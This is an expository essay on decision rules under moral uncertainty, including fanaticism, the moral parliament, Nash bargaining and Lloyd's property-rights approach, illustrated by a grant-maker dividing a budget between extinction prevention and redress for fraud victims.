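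A defender of upper limits could argue that moral theories must have one because rational people's preferences must. But Baker thinks it can be rational to value each additional happy day of life as much as the last. MacAskill and colleagues also have doubts about limits, because with a limit, what someone should do now can depend on how much good or bad happened in the distant past, and the recommendations become bizarre as the total approaches the limit.

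Another way to stop one theory from dominating is to be cautious in pursuing choiceworthiness. On Lara Buchak's theory, which Pettigrew used in his argument about extinction, a cautious person might replace a probability with its square. A credence of one in 1,000 then counts as one in a million, but a theory can still dominate if its stakes are a thousand times larger. Treating very small probabilities as zero would prevent this, but it would also make a penny that came with a tiny chance of catastrophe as good as a free penny.

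Baker takes more seriously the proposal to convert choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. He uses the function

*U*(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x*/100)

*U* is almost equal to *x* when *x* is small, but *U* never exceeds 100. In his example, the function prevents a theory with a credence of one in 100,000 from determining the choice.

| | Moderate theory (credence 99.999%) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.001%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
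|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

Baker objects that the function also hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose we have 49% credence in one theory and 51% in its rival. The first option is worth 100,000 on the first theory and nothing on the rival, while the second is worth 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first theory. The function converts both large values to almost exactly 100, so the second option narrowly wins, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

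The same function would make the grant-maker's choice depend on the size of her budget. With a single unit to give, the expected utilities are about 26.7 for E and 2.8 for P. If she has to give 100 units to one aim or the other, they are 91.5 for E and 92.6 for P. The larger sum is worth at least 100 on every theory for either aim, so *U* has begun to level off on all of them and the total view has lost its advantage. She would give a budget of £1 to preventing extinction but a budget of £100 to present harms, even though her views had not changed. A higher limit would restore E's lead, but she would need a reason to choose it other than that result.

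Baker also argues that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether caution of this kind is appropriate. That person would then have to weigh the cautious rule against the original one. As a theory's stakes rise, the choice becomes more and more important under the original rule, while its importance hardly changes under the cautious rule, so the fanatical result may return at this higher level. Baker doesn't claim that it must, because there is no accepted theory of how to weigh such rules against each other. One way to avoid the problem is to hold that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure which it is. But this is close to Harman's view of morality, which anyone who uses the original rule has already rejected.

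Another proposal is to ignore any theory we know to be false. We know Pascal's mugger is lying, so we may leave his story out of the calculation even if its probability isn't exactly zero. Baker thinks we don't know enough about ethics to do the same with high-stakes moral theories. Kant may have been right that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and longtermists may be right about the importance of the distant future.

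We also don't know that all amplified theories are false. Suppose that a theory counts as fanatical once its stakes reach some threshold. If someone rejected a theory exactly at that threshold for being too extreme, she would probably also have rejected one with slightly lower stakes, which might have been true. So although she was right about the first theory, she didn't know that it was false, because she could too easily have been wrong.

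In defense of the rule, MacAskill and colleagues say that fanaticism is a general problem for decisions under uncertainty, and that whatever solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty. Baker's objections weaken this answer, since neither ignoring known falsehoods nor setting a limit carries over neatly. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe problems of its own. Most people would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in return for a far larger benefit, but someone who accepts enough such trades in a row will end up preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain but modest one. To avoid this, she must refuse a trade that looks attractive. Wilkinson adds that the choices of someone who avoids fanaticism may also have to depend on remote events she can't affect, including events in ancient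 Egypt.

Baker replies that rival approaches to moral uncertainty aren't fanatical, which is a reason to prefer them. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several approaches that avoid comparing stakes across theories, including variance normalization, can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse on every theory she has any credence in.

Makins suggests that the grant-maker put into the formula how much she would want to choose an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the option has on that theory. She might want to prevent extinction very much if the total view were true, but not a trillion times as much as anything else. This makes the rule less fanatical for her, though not for someone whose desires would grow in proportion to the stakes. It also makes the result depend on how strongly morality motivates her. That is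 natural to consider if the rule is about pursuing one's aims rationally, but less so if she wants to know what she owes to other people.

### Infinite stakes and absolute bans

Fanaticism gives a theory enormous influence, but as long as all the numbers are finite, a large enough gain on other theories can still outweigh it. Lexical priority arises only if at least one theory has infinite or lexically ordered values. Suppose the grant-maker gives 0.1% credence to a theory on which any increase in humanity's chance of survival outranks everything else. We can write the value of an option as a pair of numbers and compare the second numbers only if the first are equal. Each unit to E is worth (1, 0) on this theory, while all values on the other theories go in the second place. The expected value of a unit is then about (0.001, 251.5) for E and (0, 2.8) for P. E ranks higher, and would still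 rank higher if P became a billion times as effective.

But theories that protect people alive now can have lexically ordered values too. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he has some credence in an absolute ban on lying. If breaking the ban is infinitely bad, lying has an expected value of minus infinity, however small his credence in the ban. He should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely bad, which gives not lying an expected value of minus infinity too. In practice, every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong. We can't subtract one infinity from the other, so the rule can't rank the options, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks" it.

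Doug can't solve the problem by giving absolutism zero credence, since then no argument or evidence could ever change his mind about it. Leaving out absolutism wouldn't be enough anyway. Baker points out that a world with infinitely many happy people is infinitely good on the total view. If the future might contain infinitely many people, and their lives might be good or bad, the total view alone can leave the value of survival undefined.

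One repair is to choose the option with the highest probability of an infinitely good result minus its probability of an infinitely bad one. Baker rejects this because it would rank near-certain, terrible suffering with a slightly better chance of infinite value above a guaranteed good that is astronomically large but finite. Another repair is to use a number system in which one can subtract infinities. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness then gives an answer again, but theories with infinite stakes still determine what it is.

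If the grant-maker uses pairs of numbers, the answer may favour present harms. Suppose she also gives 0.2% credence to an absolute ban on wronging living people, and that withholding any of the 30 units her foundation owes to fraud victims would break it. For each owed unit she diverts to E, the survival theory adds 0.001 to the first number and the ban subtracts 0.002. The total is negative, so P gets the first 30 units, however little they achieve on the other theories. Once she has paid the debt, the ban no longer applies, and E gets the remaining 70. If breaking the ban were only a third as bad, the total would be positive and E would get everything. These results depend on two theories that together get 0.3% of her credence, and on how one kind of infinite importance compares with another.

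MacAskill and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the influence of absolutist theories. The first is to treat these theories as only ranking options, so that they assign no infinite values. The second is to change how their values are compared with those of other theories. An absolutist holds that breaking an absolute prohibition is infinitely worse than failing to save a life. This could mean that breaking it is infinitely bad, or that breaking it is bad to an ordinary degree and saving lives hardly matters by comparison. On the second reading, absolutism does not automatically outweigh the other theories. MacAskill and colleagues find the first reading more natural but recommend giving some credence to each.

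The grant-maker could treat the theory that gives survival lexical priority in the same way. On that theory, preventing extinction might have ordinary importance and everything else infinitely less. The grant-maker's 0.1% credence in the theory would then add almost nothing to E's score, and the choice would again depend on finite amounts.

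## Favourite theories, votes and the moral parliament

If the grant-maker maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she gives her whole budget to E, because so much more is at stake on the total view than on her other theories. If she doubts that the theories share a scale, she could use a rule that depends only on how likely each theory is and which option it favours.

### Following the likeliest theory

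People who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians often deal with their doubts by acting on the theory they find most plausible. Under the favourite-theory rule, everyone should do this, choosing an option that is permissible on the theory in which they have the most credence. For the grant-maker, that is justice-centred deontology, at 0.35, so all 100 units go to P. The rule doesn't require her to compare stakes between theories, and Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) argues that it also keeps a person's choices consistent over time.

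An obvious worry is that the other three theories, which together have 0.65 of her credence, all favour E. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* adds that uncertainty has no real effect on what people do under this rule. The grant-maker would spend the money the same way if she were certain of deontology.

The result also depends on how finely she divides theories. Suppose she notices that her deontology covers two views. On one, her foundation owes the fraud victims redress because it profited from the fraud, and on the other because it sold the software carelessly. She finds them equally plausible, so each gets 0.175. Both still favour P, but the total view, at 0.25, is now her favourite theory, so all the money goes to E. If she then divides each of the other three theories in two as well, the deontological views are again the most probable and the money goes back to P. Her estimate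 of how likely it is that P should come first stays the same throughout.

To avoid this, she needs a principled way to decide when two views count as one theory. Gustafsson and Torpman propose that two views count as one only if she is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues object that almost everyone would then have very little credence in even their favourite theory. They imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, but is unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off. Her 98% is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism, which disagree only in rare cases. All 98 favour an equal distribution of some resources over an unequal one with a slightly larger total benefit. Under the favourite-theory rule, Tracy must choose the unequal one, because utilitarianism has more credence than any single version of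 prioritarianism.

Gustafsson replies that this objection needs a further assumption. This may be that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that is a rival rule with its own problems. Or it may be that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and the favourite-theory rule can use it. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether the grant-maker's two deontological views belong together, and her whole budget depends on that.

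### Following the likeliest option

Under the rival favourite-option rule, people choose the option most likely to be permissible. If each of the grant-maker's theories permits only the option it ranks highest, E has a 0.65 probability of being permissible and P has 0.35, so E gets all 100 units. Dividing deontology in two makes no difference, because the probabilities of the two halves still add up to 0.35.

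But this rule can never select an option that is second best on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. She has three options. The first is right if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, but the rule excludes it because it has no chance of being right. The joint project, which won under variance normalization, ranks second on all four of the grant-maker's theories, so the rule would exclude it even if it were almost as good as the best option on each.

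Gustafsson no longer defends the favourite-theory rule, because both rules, like variance normalization, can commit people to a plan that is worse on every theory. Suppose the grant-maker is evenly divided between two theories and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, though she can't tell which. She will then choose between a bold grant, worth 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a cautious grant, worth 4 on both. Both rules tell her to make the bold grant, whichever theory the paper supports. But if either theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so on that theory the plan is worth

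0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

The cautious grant is worth 4. She therefore knows in advance, without comparing the two theories' scales, that she is following the worse plan. She could commit now to the cautious grant, but under these rules that would mean ignoring the new moral evidence when it arrived. Gustafsson argues that any rule that avoids comparing stakes between theories has this problem, unless it lets options that are no longer available affect the choice.

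### From a metaphor to a voting procedure

Nick Bostrom suggested a way to let less likely theories influence the result without dominating it. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), a short blog post about work with Toby Ord, he asks readers to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and you should do what they decide. Someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, for example, might donate part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Under both favourite rules, she would donate nothing if keeping the money were best according to egoism. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" that seemed roughly right, and admitted that it left much open.

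Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made it more definite. Their preferred version works as follows:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, the grant-maker's total view has 25, the present-people view 20, deontology 35, and the heritage and virtue view 20.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can propose new options and agree to support a compromise.
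3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery decides, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

In proportional chances voting, a lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ten delegates out of 100 who vote together therefore control a tenth of the chances, so even a large majority has a reason to negotiate with them. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a bloc of 51 delegates could ignore everyone else.

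A real lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone had voted for. Newberry and Ord avoid this by adopting Bostrom's earlier suggestion that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. The deception works because the delegates are imaginary and know only what we stipulate. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses the idea that a powerful AI could simulate such a parliament to decide how to act. If the delegates were simulated in detail, they might work out how the votes are really counted.

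Newberry and Ord test the moral parliament on Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view on which pigs matter but clams don't, which favours the linguine, and 10% to a view on which all animals matter, which favours the curry. The remaining 20% goes to a view that forbids pork but permits either of the other meals. The favourite-theory rule selects the pie, and the favourite-option rule selects the linguine, which is permissible on views with 50% of her credence. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They imagine how the delegates would negotiate rather than calculate the result, so someone who imagined tougher negotiators might reach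 a different answer.

### The vote on the budget

If the grant-maker's delegates vote without bargaining, 65 choose E and 35 choose P. The lottery would give E a 65% chance of the whole budget, but the vote is actually decided by plurality, so E gets all of it.

Bargaining can change this if the joint project is available. The table shows the expected value of the lottery and of two possible compromises under each theory, given as the average value of a unit on that theory's own scale.

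| Theory | Delegates | Lottery (65% E, 35% P) | All to the joint project | 40 units to E, 60 to the joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 25 | 650.35 | 700 | 820 |
| Present-people view | 20 | 2.65 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Justice-centred deontology | 35 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Heritage and virtue view | 20 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Delegates for the present-people view prefer the lottery to giving everything to the joint project. But the mixed grant is better than the lottery on all four theories, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it. It spares the deontologists a 65% chance that E gets everything, and the other delegates a 35% chance that P does. If the 65 delegates who favour E had known that the option with the most votes would win, they would have had no reason to negotiate. Bargaining theories are attempts to specify which compromise the delegates should choose when several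 would benefit them all.

Without the joint project, the delegates may have nothing to gain from a deal, because the value of a unit is constant and a 65–35 split is therefore worth as much on each theory as the lottery. If they don't agree on a split for that reason, E wins the vote and takes the whole budget. But if the first units spent on each aim do the most good, a 65–35 split is better than the lottery on every theory. So whether P gets any money can depend on practical facts about the grants, even if her credences stay the same.

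The total view has 25 delegates whether a unit to E is worth 1,000 or 10^20. The parliament therefore follows a version of the principle of equal say, which *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls Proportional Say, and so avoids fanaticism. The stakes within each theory still determine which compromises its delegates will accept, and delegates can use their influence mainly to prevent the results they think worst.

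Newberry and Ord also think the parliament finds compromises better than maximizing expected choiceworthiness does. Suppose option A is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and C is worth 6 on both. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects C only if neither theory has more than 60% of the total weight, where weight is credence multiplied by the exchange rate between the theories. If C were worth 4 on both, the rule would never select it. In the budget example, the joint project has an expected choiceworthiness of about 178 per unit, compared with 251.75 for E, so the rule selects E.

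This argument is stronger when the compromise, C, is better on both theories than a lottery between A and B. If each theory has half the delegates, the lottery is worth 5 on both theories, so the delegates have good reason to agree on C when it is worth 6. But when C is worth 4, they would rather have the lottery, unless they are averse to risk. The parliament has a clearer advantage when the theories' scales differ greatly, because multiplying one theory's values by a thousand doesn't affect what its delegates would accept.

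### Cycles, and how much to decide at once

The moral parliament is a family of procedures, because there are many ways to vote and each has some serious defect. Newberry and Ord point out that we can describe even the rival rules as parliaments. Under the favourite-theory rule, the largest party has absolute power. The favourite-option rule resembles approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable, except that they can't make deals. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness resembles a system in which delegates score each option and the highest total wins.

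The choice of rule can greatly change the outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* simulates parliaments that divide money among invented charitable projects. In one test, two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, roughly reflecting the moral views that people in the effective altruism movement had reported in a 2019 survey. The delegates chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The favourite-theory rule strongly favoured preventing catastrophes, while maximizing expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI risk and the welfare of shrimp. Ranked-choice voting favoured the shrimp, and approval voting spread the money across all three areas. These results depend on rough guesses about how much good each project would do, but the guesses and the delegates were the same under every rule.

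Voting can also produce rankings that go in circles. In Newberry and Ord's example, three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

In a choice between A and B, theories 1 and 3 favour A, so A wins by two to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. The parliament's choice then depends on the order of the votes. If it first compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up with C, but if it starts with B and C, it ends up with A. The grant-maker doesn't face such a cycle in choosing between E, P and the joint project, because 65 of her delegates rank E first, but she could easily face one with a different set of grants.

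Taking decisions one at a time creates another problem. Suppose her delegates form three blocs: 25 for the total view, 35 for deontology, and 40 for the other two views together. Over the year, they vote on three proposals, each of which makes things better by 1 according to two blocs and worse by 3 according to the third. A different bloc loses each time. Any two blocs have a majority, so if the delegates vote on each proposal separately and no compromise is available, all three pass. Each bloc gains 1 twice and loses 3 once, which leaves it worse off by 1 than if the parliament had rejected all three.

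The delegates would never have passed all three proposals if they had considered them together. Newberry and Ord see this as a dilemma. The more decisions the parliament takes at once, the better it can avoid plans that are worse on every theory, but the problem disappears only if it decides everything a person will ever do at once. Nobody can list all the choices of a lifetime or work out how imaginary delegates would bargain over them. Newberry and Ord recommend using the parliament for decisions where the moral stakes aren't trivial and the options are reasonably clear. A yearly budget seems to qualify, though a series of yearly budgets could still add up to a plan that no theory would choose.

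They think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting such problems. They cite Nick Beckstead, who showed that every way of handling uncertainty about facts is either reckless or too timid about tiny chances of enormous gains, or else inconsistent across different sets of options. The parliament is inconsistent in this way. Someone who minds this inconsistency more than fanaticism has a reason to go back to maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

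### What lexical priority can win in a parliament

When the grant-maker maximized expected choiceworthiness, a theory that gave survival lexical priority could decide the outcome even if she gave it only 0.1% credence. In a parliament, that theory needs votes to win. Suppose five of her 100 delegates represent such a theory and the other 95 care only about P. If nobody bargains, E has a 5% chance in the lottery, but it actually gets nothing because P has the most votes.

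The five delegates can do better by making a deal. Suppose the good done by each aim is proportional to the square root of the money it receives, so that 25 units do half as much good as 100. A 5% chance of 100 units for E is then worth as much as 0.25 units for certain. The other 95 delegates would give up to 9.75 units to remove the 5% chance that P gets nothing. Any deal that gives E between 0.25 and 9.75 units is therefore better than the lottery for both sides.

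The five have no principled reason to hold out for more than the others will give. On their theory, any increase in the chance of survival matters more than anything else, so they must accept a small grant to E if the alternative is a lottery with a smaller expected benefit for survival. Delegates for an absolute prohibition may be less flexible. Rethink Priorities notes that deontologists might care more about what is permissible than about value, and so behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament. A delegate who thought it forbidden to vote for any grant that left the fraud victims unpaid might refuse every compromise.

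A majority for lexical priority would probably not secure the whole budget. With 51 delegates, it would win a plurality vote if nobody bargained, but its delegates believe they face a lottery with a 49% chance that E gets nothing. On the same assumption about returns, they would accept any deal that gave E more than about 26 units, and the other 49 would accept any deal that gave E less than about 76. The grant-maker could therefore think it more likely than not that survival comes before everything else and still give at least 24 of her 100 units to P.

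## Bargaining and dividing resources among theories

The delegates in a moral parliament may find many deals that are better for all of them than a lottery, and the parliament's rules don't settle which one they will choose. The best-known answer for bargaining between people is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply it to moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Their model can divide the grant-maker's budget between E and P even when the last unit spent on each aim does as much good as the first.

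### Multiplying the gains

The model starts from a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. A theory's gain from an option is how much better that option is than the disagreement point, measured on the theory's own scale. Options that are worse than the disagreement point on any theory drop out. For an option *A* and theories numbered 1 to *k*, the grant-maker then maximizes

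*g*₁(*A*)^*p*₁ × *g*₂(*A*)^*p*₂ × … × *g*ₖ(*A*)^*p*ₖ

where *g*₁(*A*) is the gain from *A* on theory 1 and *p*₁ is her credence in that theory.

Multiplying gains favours deals that benefit every theory. If two theories have equal credence, a deal in which each gains 5 is better than one in which they gain 2 and 8, because 5 × 5 is more than 2 × 8.

In the budget example, let *x* be the share of the money that goes to E, and suppose that without a deal each theory would get the option it ranks lowest. On the total view, the worst option is to give everything to P, and the gain from giving a share *x* to E is 99,900*x*. The gains are 100*x* on the present-people view and 200*x* on the heritage view. On deontology, the worst option is to give everything to E, and the gain is 400(1 − *x*). The product is

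(99,900*x*)^0.25 × (100*x*)^0.20 × (200*x*)^0.20 × (400(1 − *x*))^0.35

The constants raise the product by the same factor for every split, so she can ignore them and maximize

*x*^0.65 × (1 − *x*)^0.35

The credence-weighted product of the two shares is about 0.52 when E gets 65 units, 0.42 when E gets 90, and zero when E gets all 100. It is highest at 65, so she gives E 65 units and P 35. With constant returns and only two aims, E's share of the budget equals her credence that E ranks first.

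Because the constants don't matter, the result would be the same if a unit to E were worth 10^20 on the total view, and she needs no exchange rate between theories. The result also doesn't depend on how finely she divides the theories. If she splits deontology into two views with a credence of 0.175 each, their exponents still add up to 0.35. Under the favourite-theory rule, the same split moved the entire budget from P to E.

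### What happens without a deal

Bargaining between theories depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. A trade union with a large strike fund, for example, can negotiate a better wage because it has less to lose if there is no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that nothing determines the disagreement point between theories, since the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider using each theory's worst option, a lottery weighted by credence, like the one in the moral parliament, or a fixed default such as doing nothing.

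If E and P are the only options, using the lottery as the disagreement point also gives a 65–35 split, because any other split is worse than the lottery on at least one theory. If the default is to leave the money unspent, E gets 64.8 units, which is close to 65 only by coincidence. Suppose deontology valued a unit to E at 4 instead of 1, and a unit to P still at 5. With the lottery or the worst options as the disagreement point, E would still get 65 units. With unspent money as the default, E would get all 100, because deontologists would think either use of the money far better than none, which would leave their delegates in a weak position to insist on P.

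The choice matters even more when the joint project is available. With the values used earlier for that project, the formula gives these results:

| What happens without a deal | Units to E | Units to P | Units to the joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery weighted by credence | 44 | 0 | 56 |
| Each theory gets its worst option | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Nobody spends the money | 0 | 0 | 100 |

As before, delegates for the present-people view prefer the lottery to putting everything into the joint project, so they will insist on at least 30 units for E if the alternative is the lottery. They will settle for much less if the alternative is to give everything to P, which they value at 2 per unit.

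An option that nobody would choose can also shift the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker with three serious applications and a fourth to research migraines by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. The fourth shouldn't affect his choice among the other three. But suppose our grant-maker can also fund the project that the present-people and heritage views treat as a disaster. If failure to agree means the worst available option for each theory, E's share falls from 65 units to about 42, because almost any split is now an enormous gain on two of the theories that favour E. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. They add that the same fix works for variance normalization, so it gives bargaining no advantage.

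Bargaining is also not completely immune to fanaticism. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory on which a unit is worth 1,001 in P and 1,000 in E, and 1% in a theory on which it is worth 1 in P and 11 in E. If the disagreement point is leaving the money unspent, E gets everything, which seems sensible here because the likelier theory treats the two aims as almost equally good. But if the disagreement point is each theory's worst option, E gets only one unit.

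### Trading one decision for another

Bargaining can give much more to preventing extinction if the delegates have something else to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally unsure between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory and has two decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to homeless people. The choiceworthiness of each combination is as follows:

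| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction prevention | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction prevention | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

Greaves's slides on the same case, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, use the lottery as the disagreement point. The lottery has an even chance of producing either theory's favourite combination, so it is worth 0 on both. The Nash solution is to let the two die and fund extinction prevention, which is worth 9 on both. This spends the money as utilitarianism recommends and respects the common-sense ban on killing, and on each theory it is worth only 1 point less than that theory's favourite combination.

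Extinction prevention therefore gets the whole $1 million, although half of Jenny's credence is in a theory that favors helping homeless people. On that common-sense theory, giving them the money is better by only 1 point, while letting the two die is better by 19. If we swap these numbers, the proposed deal is worth 9 to the utilitarians but −9 on the common-sense theory, so its delegates prefer the lottery. Both sides now care mainly about the money, so neither can offer the other much, and they divide the money about equally.

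Our grant-maker is closer to the second case, because redress for fraud victims is what her deontologists care about. They might still accept less than 35 units for P in return for something they value more, such as the foundation selling its shares in companies that profit from fraud. If the other delegates hardly minded the sale, this trade would leave more for E without anyone changing her view about extinction.

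Jenny's deal is possible only if she considers both decisions together. If she takes them one at a time, neither side has anything to trade, and under the model she should toss a coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of killing one person and giving the money to homeless people, which is bad on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. As with voting, the delegates can't settle a lifetime's choices at once, and any smaller set of choices seems arbitrary.

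Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should accept the deal. This is reasonable in her case, but it makes the right grant depend on how far ahead someone can plan. A foundation that can settle a ten-year strategy might have to divide this year's money differently from one that can only plan a year ahead, even if both have the same credences and projects to choose from.

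### Why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have doubts

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, partly because of the problem of small worlds. If the theories agree that two decisions are separate, someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness on a fixed common scale gets the same result whether they make them separately or together.

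Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also think bargaining recommends splitting a budget for the wrong reason. In the formula, giving 65 units to E and 35 to P is as good as a lottery with a 65% chance that E gets all 100, because every theory values the two equally. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where everything goes. According to the slides, people feel the same urge to divide their money when they are unsure only about the facts, such as which of two charities is more effective, and bargaining between moral theories can't explain that.

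The formula also can't distinguish between the grant-maker's options if she gives even 1% credence to the view that nothing matters morally. On that view, no option is better than any other, so every gain is zero and so is every product. Under expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, such a theory adds the same amount to every option and has no effect. She could exclude it from the bargaining, but a theory that barely preferred E to P would still have its full influence, as with variance normalization.

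Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the best case for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, if fanaticism is a fault. They softened their verdict in the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote. There they write that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior."

### Giving each theory its own money

If people want to divide their donations in proportion to their credences, it is simpler to divide the money first and negotiate afterwards. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd proposes treating each theory as a person who owns a share of the donor's money equal to the donor's credence in it. The owners may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other.

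Lloyd's main example is a banker who plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that strongly favours global health charities, and 40% in one that strongly favours protecting future generations from climate change. Each theory is allotted a share of the money equal to her credence in it. No trade between them would be better by the standards of both, so 60% goes to global health and 40% to future generations. Lloyd finds this split intuitively right and compares it with what other rules recommend.

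| Rule | Global health | Future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 100% | 0% |
| Favourite option | 100% | 0% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 0% |
| Nash bargaining, both theories neutral about risk | 60% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining, health theory averse to risk | about 50% | about 50% |
| Property rights | 60% | 40% |

The result for expected choiceworthiness assumes that, on each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in its favourite cause as in the other. If *h* is the percentage that goes to global health, the expected choiceworthiness is

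0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*

which is highest when *h* is 100. If the difference between the causes were more than one and a half times as large on the future-generations theory as on the health theory, all the money would go to future generations instead. So this rule can ignore either theory, depending on the exchange rate.

In the fifth row, the health theory values a share *h* of the money at √*h*, and the disagreement point is the lottery. On this theory, a certain 36% is as good as a 60% chance of everything, because √0.36 is 0.6, so its delegate will accept less than 60% to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The share is even lower, about 43%, if the disagreement point is each theory's worst option. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral theory should lose money for being cautious. Under his proposal, an owner who can't reach a deal spends her own share, so caution doesn't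 weaken her position.

Owners can also trade over time. In another of Lloyd's cases, a donor with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and will get another 100 later. The first theory cares most about something she can buy only now, and the second about something she can buy only later. The result is worth 750 on each theory if the owners spend their halves separately, but 1,100 on each if the first theory's owner controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later. If the grant-maker expected the risk of extinction to be much higher in the next decade than afterwards, the delegates for E might similarly want most of the money now in return for giving it up later. Deontologists would have good reason to refuse, because some of the fraud victims might die before the foundation paid them.

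If the donor's credences change in the meantime, Lloyd thinks she should follow the contract the owners would have made if she had always had her present credences and evidence, not the original one. She then doesn't keep allocating money to a theory she has largely abandoned just because she used to believe it.

Supporters of expected choiceworthiness may object that the grant-maker should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, where we don't usually give each possibility its own budget. Lloyd answers that repeated factual gambles, unlike moral ones, tend to average out. Someone betting on many rolls of a die will probably do well by maximizing expected value each time. But if the total view is false, it is false every time the grant-maker relies on it, so further grants won't make up for the mistake.

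Lloyd's proposal has a drawback if moral theories share a scale. If the grant-maker replaces her total view with an amplified version, on which everything matters a hundred times as much, that version still gets only a quarter of the money. Lloyd denies that such comparisons between theories make sense. Anyone who accepts them, as MacAskill and colleagues do, will think the fixed share fails to reflect the higher stakes.

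### Existential risk against global poverty

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, applies a similar idea, which he calls internal bargaining, to a case close to the grant-maker's. Someone has 60% credence in a total utilitarian theory on which the priority is preventing existential risks, such as those from unsafe AI, and 40% in a person-affecting view on which the priority is helping people in poverty. On the utilitarian theory, money does hundreds of times as much good preventing existential risks as it does helping people in poverty.

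Under both the favourite-theory rule and expected choiceworthiness, all the money goes to existential risk. Plant notes that under expected choiceworthiness this would be true even with only 1% credence in total utilitarianism. Internal bargaining gives 60% to existential risk and 40% to poverty, and at 1% credence it would give existential risk only 1%. He thinks this explains why many people want to fund several causes when they are unsure about morality.

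The 40% for poverty assumes that the person-affecting view ranks poverty first. In the budget example, the present-people view ranks E first, so its share goes to E. Someone with Plant's credences could give all the money to preventing extinction if a grant reduced the risk within our lifetimes cheaply enough. How much she gives to present needs therefore depends on more than her credence in a person-affecting view.

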